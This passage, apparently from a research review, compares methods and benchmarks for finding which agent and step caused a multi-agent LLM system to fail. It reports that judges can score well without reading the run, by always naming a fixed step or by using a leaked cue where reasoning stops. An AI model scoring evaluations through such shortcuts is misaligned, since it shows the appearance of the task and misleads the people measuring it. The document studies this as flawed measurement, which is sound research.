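With a plain prompt, the newer models do about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues used only part of the benchmark, and their percentages match 63 short and 28 long runs, so one long run changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. The commercial models found the right step in 25% to 39% of long runs, compared with at most 11% for the small open models given the same kind of prompt, though Zheng and colleagues describe this advantage as modest.

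Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Liao and colleagues used a baseline's published figures when these were higher than those from their own reproduction. In the table, AgenTracer averages about 64% for agents and 32% for steps over all 184 runs. The same model scored 50.0% and 26.6% when *ASCon* tested it on the benchmark.

### Scoring well without reading the run

A judge can sometimes match the labels by relying on their usual positions. Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On the short runs of Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, as often as the judge in the table that read the whole transcript. On the long runs, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, more than twice as often as that judge.

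The effect was much larger for the customer-service agents. When an agent gave up, the researchers labelled the point where it did so, usually at the end of the run. In three of the five sets of runs, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. For failures where replay could verify the decisive step, a step's position was almost useless for identifying it.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore subtract the best such rule's score from a judge's accuracy. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the methods they ran on agent transcripts reliably beat the rule, but several published systems did, scoring up to 3.2 times as high.

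They also found that a judge may fail because its definition of the decisive step differs from the one used for the labels. The judge Mistral-Small-24B matched the labels in 41% of one set of airline runs and 5% of another. When they specified in its instructions that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%. It had apparently been picking an earlier cause, which is also a reasonable reading of the task.

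Judges trained on a benchmark can learn cues other than evidence of fault. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the ALFAgent collection, the point where an agent's written reasoning stops reveals the label. Models trained on those labels scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Adding relevant reasoning after that point lowered the trained models' scores by 31 to 99 points.

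Researchers can get more dependable labels by causing failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *AgenTracer* also used inserted errors, along with counterfactual replay, to label its training data. Because the original run succeeded without the inserted error, the step containing that error fits the definition of Liao and colleagues well. It may not be the decisive step for Chen and colleagues, since a later checker could have been responsible for catching the error. Inserted errors may also differ from those that agents make on their own.

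### What fuller traces add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In the hotel run, this kind of record would not show whether the checker ever saw the price limit. If the checker saw only the planner's version of the task, blaming it would be unreasonable. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When are ones developers cannot reliably attribute from outputs alone.

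The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems, and includes each agent's inputs and instructions and the design of the system. A judge that could look up parts of this record named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, it scored 54% and 17%. The TraceElephant paper reports the differences as relative gains of 22% and 76%, which makes the benefit look much larger for steps than for agents, but the gains are similar in percentage points (12 and 13).

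Rerunning parts of the failed run to check steps flagged by the judge added less. It raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, about seven more runs out of 220, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The replay changed only one step at a time, so these results don't show how much a full analysis of the agents' counterfactual effects could add.

Early errors remained hard to find. For Magentic-One, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often has no visible consequences until later steps fail.

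### Inside the judging models

A judge that names the wrong step may still have information about the right one. To test this, Zheng and colleagues applied linear probes, like those used on Othello-GPT, to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model read a failed run, a probe scored the model's activations at the end of every step, and the highest-scoring step was the probe's answer.

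The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. On the short runs, Qwen 7B found the right step at most 14.3% of the time with any of three prompting methods, while a probe on its activations found it 47.6% of the time. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

The probe results don't fully justify that name. The probes were trained on labelled runs, while the prompted models received no labelled examples, so some of the probes' advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits, such as which kinds of agent they usually blamed. A probe reached 36.5% even on a model with half a billion parameters, which probably can't follow the causes of a team's failure in any depth. Always naming the first step gives only 15.9%, so fixed positions don't fully explain the probes' results.

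In the second experiment, the researchers changed the models' answers with a method they call grafting. They first used labelled runs to find attention heads that put most of their attention on the faulty step. They then found the heads that most influenced the step number the model writes. When the model judged a new run, the researchers chose a step by taking a vote among the first set of heads, then pushed the second set towards that step's number. Grafting raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on the short runs from 14.3% to 30.2% and Gemma 4B's from 11.1% to 22.2%.

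The gain shows that some heads carry information about the faulty step that the model's answer does not reflect. It doesn't show that the model had identified the step but left it out of its answer, because a strong enough intervention would make the model write whatever step the heads indicated. The researchers needed labels to choose the first set of heads, although grafting needs none for a new run.

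### Following an error from agent to agent

After the planner leaves out the price limit, every later step that follows the plan looks wrong too. Some methods try to separate the step that introduces an error from the later steps that only pass it on.

EMFA, the method of Liao and colleagues, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the earlier steps whose information it used. A language model then reads these steps in order and marks where an error appears, spreads, changes or gets corrected. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeatedly attempt the same problem without progress. Each search yields up to two candidate steps, and the language model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

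EMFA reruns nothing at this last stage. This is a weak point, because Lu and colleagues found that language models often mispredict how a team would perform after a change. However, they studied removing agents rather than repairing single steps.

To see whether tracing errors helps, Liao and colleagues changed how EMFA finds its suspects and kept the final stage the same:

| How EMFA finds suspects | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
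|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model picks them directly | 42.1 | 29.4 | 53.5 | 19.0 |
| Tracing errors only | 44.4 | 33.3 | 55.2 | 31.0 |
| Tracing errors and finding loops | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |

Tracing errors raised step accuracy by 12 points on the long runs, where errors can spread through more steps, but by only 4 points on the short ones. It hardly changed agent accuracy. Adding loops raised agent accuracy by 19 points on the long runs, but improved step accuracy there by only one run out of 58. A loop may show which agent is stuck without showing the step where the trouble began.

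*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a model on successful runs instead. The model scores how unusual each step is and compares that with the score of the step that led to it. A large increase suggests that the error began at the later step. If the earlier step was equally unusual, the later one probably inherited the problem.

*ASCon* tests more directly whether knowing who acted helps. It builds a description of each agent from the agent's role and all its steps, then uses that description when scoring each step. Removing the descriptions from step scoring lowered step accuracy from 66.2% to 61.1% on 790 test runs. Agent accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 82.0%, because the model still used the descriptions to score the agents themselves. The drop in step accuracy is modest evidence that knowing who acted helps, since the full model's step accuracy is 63.3%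 in the paper's main results, about 3 points lower than in this comparison.

The test also casts some doubt on the value of detailed maps of who used whose information. *ASCon* normally links each step only to the one before and the one after. When the researchers replaced these links with dependencies inferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, step accuracy fell by about 6 points on both programming and mathematics tasks. The drop amounted to only eight programming runs and four mathematics runs, but the inferred links gave no consistent benefit on other tasks.

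*ASCon* has under 10 million parameters and did poorly by itself on Who&When, which it was not trained on. It found the right agent in 45.7% of runs and the right step in 20.1%. But adding its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt raised that model's agent accuracy from 58.7% to 67.4% and its step accuracy from 22.3% to 43.5%.

Asking a judge to name the agent before the step is a simpler way to use information about who acted. Zheng and colleagues tried this with their seven small models. On the short runs, six of the models identified the agent more accurately with this prompt than with either of the other two, but only one identified the step more accurately. Gemma 4B named the right agent in 60.3% of runs, up from 30.2%, but found the right step in only 11.1%.
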